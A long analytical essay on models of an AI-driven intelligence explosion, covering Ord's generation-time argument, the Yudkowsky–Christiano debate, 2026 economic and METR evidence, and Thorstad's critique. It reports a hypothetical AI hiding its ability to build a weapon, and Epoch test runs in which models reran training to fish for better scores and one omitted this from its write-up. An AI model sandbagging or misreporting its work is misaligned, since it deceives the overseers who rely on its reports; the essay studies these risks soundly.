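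A small example with invented numbers shows why a network matters. Machines do all the research on software and chips, and the amount of machine research is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. A 10 per cent increase in research makes software 6 per cent more efficient and chips 5 per cent faster. Either improvement alone would increase machine research by less than 10 per cent, so neither field could sustain an explosion on its own. Together they increase it by about 11 per cent, so the next round of improvements is larger.

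In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, which uses trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. They add that bottlenecks do not change this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. But Jones's later argument about weak links implies that the last few tasks could hold back growth for a long time. The two views are compatible because they differ over how soon machines will take on those last tasks, which the growth equation takes as given.

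The six years also depend on how well research can proceed in parallel. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual method as inferring an explosion from past growth rates. If algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown, returns look high enough for an explosion. This comparison gives the ratio of λ to β in Jones's equation, but the speed of the explosion depends on the difference between them. With a ratio of 1.2 and software that initially improves by 100 per cent a year, compounded continuously, A reaches infinity in 6 years if λ is 1, which means researchers never duplicate work. If λ is 0.3, it takes 20 years.

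Even the ratio can be estimated from past growth rates only if the economy is close to a steady state. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so the true ratio is 1, and research effort and software efficiency have both grown by 20 per cent a year for a long time. Research effort then starts to double every year, but software efficiency grows by only about 23 per cent in the first year. Dividing software's growth rate by that of research effort would give a ratio of about a third, which would wrongly suggest that an explosion was impossible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the return to research outside balanced growth as an open problem. Some of the most important numbers in models of the transition therefore still come from periods of steady growth.

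Another weakness is that these equations count researchers without measuring their ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This resembles Yudkowsky's point that no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Ord makes a similar point about Davidson and colleagues' model. He calls the process it describes a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

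### Ord's generation time

In all these differential equations, each improvement immediately begins to help with the next. Real improvements arrive in steps, because a company has to design, train and deploy a better system before that system can contribute to its successor. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume of the feedback rises in steps. Nobody notices steps that short, but a step in AI research can last for months or years.

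Ord therefore follows the loop one trip at a time. Let A_n be the AI's ability after n trips, and let T_n be the generation time of trip n. Ability goes to infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, since it allows infinitely many trips in a limited time.
- A_n eventually exceeds every finite level.

Any finite number of trips adds only a finite amount of ability, so ability can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many trips fit into that time. If they do, and ability has no upper limit, it passes every level before the time is up. Both conditions must hold, however easily one of them is met.

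The gain from each trip matters much less than it appears to in the differential equations. Roodman's delayed economy never reaches infinity, even though its doubling time falls towards zero, because its generation time stays the same. An AI that added only one unit of ability on each trip could reach infinity if the trips shortened quickly enough.

Whether a curve has a singularity is a poor guide to how much time people would have. Suppose the first trip takes a year. If each trip takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. If trip n takes 1/n years, the total time has no limit and there is no singularity, although more than 12,000 trips fit into the first ten years. If trip n takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, but the singularity arrives only after about 101 years.

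Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could make the generation time arbitrarily short, and he expects each improvement loop to have some minimum length. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around it, such as its tools and instructions, in seconds, but that loop would probably soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same.

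He describes what would follow in phases. At first ability grows exponentially at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time shrinks and growth accelerates. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Finally, limits on hardware, algorithms or training data cause ability to level off, possibly well below the limits of intelligence itself.

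Suppose ability doubles on every trip, the first trip takes 12 months, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Without the minimum, ability would become infinite after ten years. With it, the trips stop getting shorter after about nine years and two months. By then ability has doubled 24 times, to nearly 17 million times its starting level, and it keeps doubling every month, so the minimum removes the infinity but almost none of the danger.

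Ord draws the same conclusion about safety. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would happen every year. He also warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because slow growth at one stage can precede much faster growth later. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

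### Rivals, conflict and failed safeguards

The new models describe delays that a curve fitted to world product cannot show, but they share some of its omissions. The AI Futures Model follows a single leading project, with its own computers and staff. Its output includes no rival that might copy the project's methods or steal its software. The innovation-network model divides research into sectors rather than competing companies or states. Ord tracks one measure of ability and describes the race between developers in words, saying that a rival a few months behind would fall much further behind once progress sped up.

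*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) takes a step towards including several developers. Its central quantity compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress becomes harder. When this quantity is below 1, the effects of an improvement weaken with each development cycle. When research is already very productive, the length of the cycle limits how fast the feedback can work, much as in Ord's analysis.

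When several developers share improvements, the whole field can be self-amplifying even if no developer could sustain the process alone. Suppose each gain at one of three laboratories leads to a further gain half as large there and a gain 30 per cent as large at each of the other two. Each gain then produces further gains totalling 1.1 times its size (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3), so the gains keep growing. Slow progress at one laboratory is therefore not evidence that the field is progressing slowly. This model is closer to Hanson's picture of an economy that improves together than to Yudkowsky's single AI.

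The AI Futures Model assumes that no war or law interrupts progress. In August 2026 the modellers specified that their forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, some of them had meant to allow for slowdowns and others had not. The assumption makes the forecasts easier to interpret, and the simulated training run lets the modellers estimate how much a limit on computing power would delay the frontier. They have to supply the limit themselves, because the model does not predict whether a frightened government would impose one or attack a rival's data centres.

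These models also leave out failed safeguards, because none of them has a variable for what an AI is trying to do. Ord points out that a single AI with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors, but then sets risk aside to study the dynamics. In his equations, the corrupted line of AIs would improve exactly as fast as a safe one. Halstead considers whether alignment, the work of getting an AI to do what its developers intend, might delay automated coding, but a growth model can represent that problem only as slower progress.

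Davidson's model also leaves out sudden changes in design, since it assumes that capability rises continuously with computing power and better algorithms. Kokotajlo wondered whether forecasters should instead assign a yearly chance that a new approach changes the slope of the trend. The AI Futures Model doesn't include such changes either, although Kokotajlo expects that new approaches would soon arrive once AI had greatly sped up research.

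### Are these still smooth curves?

A critic in Yudkowsky's tradition can object that the modellers have replaced one smooth curve with several. They now model software and research taste instead of world product, but they still assume that the same formula will hold as AI improves. In 1998 Yudkowsky expected the decisive change to come when an AI understood its own architecture, and nothing in a power law for research taste corresponds to that moment. Running thousands of simulations does not add it, because each uses the same equations with different numbers.

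The modellers reply, in part, that smooth equations can have abrupt consequences. The equations in the AI Futures Model are smooth, yet a small change in the parameter b separates a takeoff of months from one of decades. Ord, like Sandberg, thinks a model can be useful before it fails. He adds that a hyperbola that fits only briefly may still cover an enormous range of ability.

They also defend the exercise as a way of making their reasoning explicit. The AI Futures Project states that nobody should trust its model completely and that many of its parameters are intuitive guesses. But written equations let people find mistakes, and the project found several of its own. Its AI 2027 model had implicitly assumed that software never becomes harder to improve. The model also contained a bug that exaggerated how much AI was speeding up research before AI could do all the coding. Correcting such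 problems and updating the inputs pushed back the project's median forecast for a superhuman coder by about five years, to the end of 2031, with improvements to the model contributing more than new evidence.

That defence justifies writing models down, but it is a weaker reason to believe their results, because a five-year shift in a forecast of under seven years came mostly from choices about what to put in the equations. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on how fast takeoff would be than on when it would happen. In December 2025 he wrote that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about particular parameters, and he did not expect much evidence within a year.

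Evidence about the date came sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in November to METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows it down. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. METR's estimate shows that the loop has started, but it gives much less information about b, which depends on whether each later doubling will be shorter than the last.

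## Whether smooth totals can hide a decisive change

A feedback loop between AI and AI research could run for some time before world product changed noticeably. Growth in world product is the average growth of the economy's parts, weighted by their size, so a small enough part can grow at almost any speed without changing the average much. Smooth growth in the total is reassuring only if the fast-growing part has to become large before it can do decisive harm.

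### A sector that quadruples every year

Suppose a new sector makes up 0.1 per cent of output and quadruples every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 per cent. Total growth in any year is then

3% + s × 297%

where s is the new sector's share of output at the start of the year, and 297 is the gap between the sector's growth of 300 per cent and everyone else's 3. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the new sector's prices fall.

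| Year | New sector's share at start of year (steady prices) | Total growth, steady prices | Total growth if the sector's prices halve every year | Total growth if the sector stays at 0.1% of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 7.4% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 19% | 5.2% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 18.5% | 58% | 7.2% | 3.3% |
| 6 | 46.9% | 142% | 11% | 3.3% |

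With steady prices, growth in the first two years would look ordinary. Annualised growth in the United States was 0.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 per cent in the second and 0.2 per cent in the fourth, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The US Bureau of Economic Analysis first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4 per cent, then raised it to 4.3 per cent less than four weeks later in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That revision is three times what the new sector adds to growth in its first year.

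The first figure that nobody could dismiss is the 7.4 per cent for year 3, which statisticians cannot publish until the year is over. Two years later, the new sector produces nearly half of total output.

A smaller starting share would delay the acceleration without giving more warning of it. If the sector began at 0.001 per cent of output, the economy would go through the same sequence about three and a half years later, at the same speed.

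Falling prices can hide the sector's growth for longer. National accounts add up cars, haircuts and software by what people pay for them, so a sector's weight depends on its share of spending. If the sector's output quadruples every year while its prices halve, spending on it only doubles, and the economy's growth reaches 7 per cent in year 5 instead of year 3. If its prices fall by 74 per cent a year, spending on it grows no faster than spending on everything else. The sector then adds at most 0.3 percentage points to growth each year, even though it does 1,024 times as much work after five years as at the start.

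Some of the work may have no price, such as when an AI company keeps its best system for its own research and sells none of the output. National accounts usually value software that a firm writes for itself at the cost of writing it. If AI makes software cheaper to write, the recorded value can fall while the amount of software rises.

Total spending is a reasonable measure of benefit to customers, because a thing becomes cheap when buyers place little value on having more of it. But it is a poor guide to danger, because prices leave out harm to people other than the buyer. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of what the United States produced from 1942 to 1945.

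None of this shows that today's totals hide anything. Most things that quadruple in one year stop growing that fast well before the sixth year, and for the first two years a passing fad would have the same small effect on output as the start of a takeoff.

### What Yudkowsky and Christiano expected to see first

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated in an online chat whether the economy would accelerate visibly before AI became able to end the world. Christiano thought it would, and his doubling test depends on it. Yudkowsky described his main expectation as "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

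Yudkowsky's reason was that world output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance, whereas an AI that built its own molecular machines could leave the trend with nothing to push it back. He also expected regulation to keep most earlier gains out of the statistics. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but getting permission to sell it took years. Similarly, a company about to end the world with its technology might be able to use it to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car.

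He gave another reason, unrelated to regulators. An AI that could hide only 95 per cent of what it was doing would have good cause to do nothing suspicious, but it could act once it could hide everything. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI that has an IQ of 200, doubling every six months, and needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best plan is to seem weaker than it is for a year, so economic growth during that year would be lower than its real ability would allow.

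Christiano expected AI to become more useful by small steps in many industries while investment rose quickly. He imagined trillions of dollars going into research, and Google and its peers growing to 10 or 20 per cent of the US economy. If a world-ending system could appear out of nowhere, he argued, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes do so too. He doubted that regulation would stop such growth everywhere, because AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and power lines, and some governments would allow it. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

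Astral Codex Ten also presents a graph in support of Christiano, in which British output rises smoothly through the Industrial Revolution. The graph suggests that great changes can arrive gradually. But a total may reveal little about them, since someone with only that curve could not have identified the period when machines replaced hand labour and much of the country moved into towns.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a test that could settle their disagreement in time. Christiano proposed testing whether world product would grow by 10 per cent in a single year before any catastrophe. He thought this very likely, but conceded that it might happen too late to be helpful. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. If the growth clearly came from AI in wide use, he said, it would look like the beginning of what Christiano had forecast. It would not refute Yudkowsky's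 view, which allowed for weaker AI to spread through enough industries to produce such growth before anyone built the dangerous kind.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had earlier considered a bet on income from Codex, OpenAI's then-new code-writing model, but they did not agree on terms. Christiano expected the income to start below $10 million a year and roughly double each year. Yudkowsky thought it might stagnate for five years or leap within two, and would have bet only that its path would be jumpier than Christiano expected. He also noted that competition can hold a company's income far below the value of what it makes.

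Christiano's forecast was easier to test early than Yudkowsky's. Christiano said his would have been wrong if AI had transformed the solar system in 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast differs most from Christiano's in its last few months, so almost nothing before then could confirm it. Christiano complained that somebody who makes no earlier predictions should not claim that events have proved him right. That is fair for judging forecasters' track records, but a forecast can be true even if nobody can check it in advance.

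In terms of the two-sector example, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about which year the new sector becomes dangerous. Christiano expected the danger to come from an industry that was already large, as in year 4 or 5, while Yudkowsky thought it could come from a prototype in year 1. Total growth does not exceed 10 per cent until year 4, so Christiano's proposed signal would give little notice even if his account were correct.

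### Ability and output in 2026

AI's measured ability is now growing much faster than its measured effect on the economy. METR usually measures ability by time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

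Businesses are changing more slowly. About a quarter of US firms use AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and the share is rising gradually.

Even a simple count of AI users depends on how firms are weighted. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* summarises an earlier Census study in which 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when firms were weighted by workforce size. The weighted figure was higher because large firms had adopted AI sooner.

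AI has so far appeared in the growth statistics mainly as construction and equipment. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported that in the first estimate for that quarter, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent and business investment as a whole at 12.7 per cent. Total output grew far more slowly, partly because companies import many of the chips, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. An imported chip is added as investment and subtracted as an import, so buying it leaves US output unchanged. Rainey also writes that data centres squeezed out home building, which fell at a rate of 3.3 per cent, but Wiseman blames high mortgage rates.

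If AI lets people produce more in the same time, productivity (output per hour of work) should rise. In November, Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate for the third quarter, an annual rate of 3.6 per cent. A month later, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics raised it to 4.9 per cent in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the fastest since 2020. Over the full year to that quarter, productivity rose only 2.4 per cent. It has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, which is faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. These figures could be used to argue for or against an AI takeoff, depending on whether one looks at the latest quarter or the longer-run average.

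Gains and losses can cancel out in job totals, as they can in output. Lichtenberg's article compares 208,000 job cuts that employers blamed on AI with 319,000 construction jobs building data centres. The net gain is 111,000 jobs, but that doesn't help a graphic designer who lacks the skills for construction work. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that the losses are concentrated in a few fields, such as marketing, design, customer service and technology, and that early-career technology workers have a higher unemployment rate than their industry as a whole. Wilkins warns against blaming AI for all of this, since evidence that AI makes workplaces more productive is still scarce.

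Comparing tenfold growth in time horizons with output growth of a few per cent exaggerates the contrast. A dollar of output has a fairly stable meaning, but as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, no measure of AI ability has a scale with equal steps. A model with ten times the time horizon is better, but nobody can say that it is ten times as able or that its work should be worth ten times as much.

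### Poor alarm or real bottleneck

On Yudkowsky's view, the figures for 2026 confirm that economic output gives poor warning of dangerous AI. AI can improve enormously while three-quarters of businesses do not use it, and it can be dangerous even if nobody buys it.

Gradualists can answer that businesses are slow for good reasons, and that the same reasons will slow a takeoff. METR's update offers some support for this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can check the answer, which isn't possible for a great deal of valuable work.

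In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares forecasts with AI companies' internal figures for the length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

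O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, find that predictions of AI's effect on output range from marginal to explosive, largely because AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence and most economists do not. The low forecasts assume slow adoption and consider only the abilities of recent models, so they are not independent evidence that later models will have little effect.

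I find it more useful to ask what each obstacle slows down. Licensing rules, old computer systems and cautious managers delay the sale of AI services but hardly affect an AI company doing research on its own machines. A shortage of chips, or poor judgement about which experiments to run, would slow both. The Census figures mostly reflect obstacles to selling and using AI, so they show that economic change is gradual but reveal little about progress inside the companies. Naam's figures are better evidence for a gradual takeoff because they come from where a takeoff would start.

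On the other side, Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of AI research without running into a shortage of computing power. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, though a shortage could still arise later.

Slow adoption may make the eventual change more abrupt. In 2021 Christiano said a hard takeoff was very likely if people at first would not or could not use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day started. All the improvement they had missed would then be available at once.

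Employment totals may be hiding a change of this kind. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, found that companies have historically waited for a downturn to make the layoffs that automation allowed, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Total employment could then stay steady for years while the number of replaceable workers rose, and drop sharply in a recession. No wave of AI layoffs came in 2026, but Goldman considers it merely delayed, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Critics in the same article suggest that managers keep people for reasons largely unrelated to output, in which case part of the wave might never come.

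### Measures that would give earlier warning

In the two-sector example, someone measuring only the new sector would see it quadruple in year 1, two years before total growth became obvious. The nearest equivalents in the real economy are AI companies' revenue and their spending on equipment. Spending should rise first, because companies build data centres before they sell what the data centres produce. But spending reflects investors' hopes, which may be wrong. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that the market values of Tesla and Bitcoin had soared without much effect on housing or steel production. Revenue is firmer evidence of usefulness, but it leaves out the work a company's AI does for the company itself.

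The share of income that goes to workers is another candidate, because it should fall if machines take over jobs faster than new ones appear, as it does in Hanson's model of machine intelligence. BLS put it at 52.7 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Monopoly profits or weaker unions could also lower it, so a record low is not proof that AI is the cause. Figures for particular occupations and age groups are more specific, and the trouble among young technology workers was visible there while total employment still looked normal.

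Tests of ability can give warning before anyone has put a model to work, but they can also surprise the people who follow them most closely. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from five. Within two months a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By November public models had reached about 27 hours on METR's new and harder tasks, which is close to the original forecast, although the change of tasks makes the comparison loose. An alarm set to a fixed number of hours could easily go off months early or late.

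The most direct measure is how much AI is speeding up AI research, because a takeoff depends on that feedback loop. It could rise while sales, employment and world product stayed on trend. Outsiders can measure it only with a company's cooperation. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access and let them publish their main conclusions about risk. But to avoid helping competitors, it removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, so the public cannot check those conclusions.

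## How long the transition would last

The speed-up in AI research that METR found at Anthropic could be the start of a takeoff, but it doesn't show how long the rest would take. That depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one, how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and how long the steps that AI can't speed up take, such as experiments, chip production and human approval.

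### Steps that AI cannot hurry

Suppose an AI company takes 12 months to produce a better model. Its staff spend five months writing code, one month choosing ideas, three months on experiments, two months on the final training run, and one month on safety tests and approval. If AI wrote the code and chose the ideas instantly, the cycle would still take six months, so the company's pace would only double. If AI also chose experiments well enough to halve the time spent on experiments and training, the cycle would fall to three and a half months, with safety tests and approval taking up nearly a third of it.

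More computers would shorten the experiments and the training run, but they require chips, and building a chip factory takes much longer than writing a program. Managers and governments decide how long approval takes. A company that kept its one-month review and finished each cycle before starting another could complete at most 12 cycles a year, however capable its AI became.

Researchers can partly make up for a shortage of computers by choosing better experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

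(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Doubling labour alone, whether human or AI, raises it by 46 per cent.

The shortest forecasts rely on a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving AI without more computers. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) as something like ten years of progress in six months. That is 20 times the normal pace. By Greenblatt's formula, research labour would have to grow about 230-fold to reach that pace on the same computers, or about 75-fold if computing power also quadrupled.

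An AI company might manage that by running many copies of a good AI researcher. However, the formula assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of computers. If researchers can only learn whether an idea works by testing it on a large model, the supply of computers limits the pace of progress, however much labour is added. Ho and Whitfill ask how much progress would accelerate if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, worked on AI. They argue that the data and assumptions in this debate are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. For instance, a company could halve the computers available to some of its teams and measure how much their work slowed.

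### How fast software improves

Researchers need a single scale of ability to measure algorithmic progress, the yearly growth in software efficiency. But any one benchmark (a standard test for AI) distinguishes only between moderately capable models, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100 per cent.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. According to Epoch AI's summary, which has the same title, they estimated each model's ability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how quickly each benchmark's scores rise as models improve. They then compared ability with the computing power used in training to separate the effect of better software from that of more computers. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

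Other estimates differ widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older figure of threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, which covers only the first stage of training. For 2023 to 2025, it estimates a gain of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, including later stages of training. This higher range measures how fast developers reduce the compute needed to reach a level that somebody has already reached. Followers can learn from the leader, so the range probably overstates how fast the leader improves.

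The table shows how long a thousandfold gain in efficiency would take at each rate. That figure is arbitrary, since nobody knows how much software progress separates human-level AI from far more capable AI.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a thousandfold gain | Time if research goes ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 7.5 months |
| 6-fold | 3.9 years | 4.6 months |
| 16-fold | 2.5 years | 3 months |
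| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 2 months |

With the highest estimate, the wait is a little over a quarter as long as with the lowest. A tenfold speed-up in research shortens it even more, so the dispute over past progress matters less than the dispute over how much AI will accelerate research.

Software progress has recently mattered more than outsiders thought, at least at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, and Kaplan said public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. If outside researchers attributed gains from software to computing power, their estimates of software progress are too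 low.

This makes a short transition more plausible, because new ideas can spread through a company faster than it can build data centres. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developing a model may take thousands of experiments that use a lot of computing power, even if the final training run uses little.

Past software gains may also have depended on growing hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes much of the progress to a few changes, especially the switch in 2017 and 2018 from an older type of neural network to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the model, so gains of this kind would be smaller in a software-only singularity, where the stock of computers stays fixed. A starting rate of sixfold a year may therefore be too optimistic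 for that scenario.

### How much AI already speeds up research

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed employee surveys, test results for released and unreleased models, and figures for staffing and training compute. They then compared the company's progress since October 2025 with its progress over the previous 19 months.

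Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, in METR's main estimate, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

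Tadepalli disputes that share. Training compute is used to train a finished model, whereas research compute runs the experiments that lead to it. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers, and Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. If so, part of the speed-up came from extra research compute, which a company cannot expand as easily as it copies software. It can divert computers from other uses for a while, but eventually it needs more chips.

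A doubled pace could also be a one-time increase. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best scores on its index began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. This was around the time that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived and the use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, increased. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations besides AI-driven research for a jump in Anthropic's scores earlier in 2026, including that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or had built an unusually large model. METR's later work makes an unusually large model a less likely explanation for the current speed-up.

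The length of a takeoff depends on whether the speed-up itself keeps growing, and the evidence on that is thin. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In one calculation they assume it was 1.2 times as fast in May. The part above 1 would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months. If that continued, progress would reach ten times its old pace in about a year. If the May figure was 1.4 instead, the same method gives more than two years, 15 months longer than the first estimate. Nobody measured the May figure closely at the time.

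Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some of the best direct evidence for a short transition, but it covers only a year and mainly concerns tasks with clear answers.

### Can AI do the research by itself?

Helping human researchers is easier than replacing them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI designed to measure the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method.

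On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But its technique slowed training considerably, and at similar running times it achieved only 15 per cent. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up.

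Newer models that had probably seen the human paper did better but still failed to match it. This suggests that AI has difficulty both having ideas and carrying them out. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies with a similar outcome. Agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

These findings are compatible with METR's. A human team can work twice as fast with assistants that could not do the research alone, just as a chemist works faster with a machine that mixes samples. Tests of whether models can do research on their own mostly help to estimate when the transition would start, since next year's models may pass tests that today's fail. They provide little evidence about how long the later stages would take.

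The misleading write-ups could lengthen the transition, because if people have to check every result, checking becomes one of the steps that AI can't speed up. A company could remove that delay by trusting its AI more, whether or not the AI had become trustworthy.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the process would go on long enough to produce a singularity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by several factors of ten. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad considers such claims extraordinary and thinks they need correspondingly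 strong evidence, not just a demonstration that such growth is physically possible.

One of his reasons for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

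Thorstad's other example is Moore's law. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the trend only by enormously increasing its labour and capital. But chips doubled in capacity about 21 times over that period, so each doubling made the next one only about 14 per cent harder. If AI running on those chips had done all the research, each doubling could have roughly doubled the research effort, far more than was needed to offset the added difficulty and keep the loop going.

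That calculation leaves out the laboratories and factories that chip research also needs, and faster chips would not increase their number. Drug research supports Thorstad's argument better, because clinical trials take time no matter how quickly scientists think. AI software probably lies between the two, since its experiments run on computers, but large experiments can take months.

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answer Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one that requires less extreme growth, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. For the strong version, they offer evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when the growth it requires would occur.

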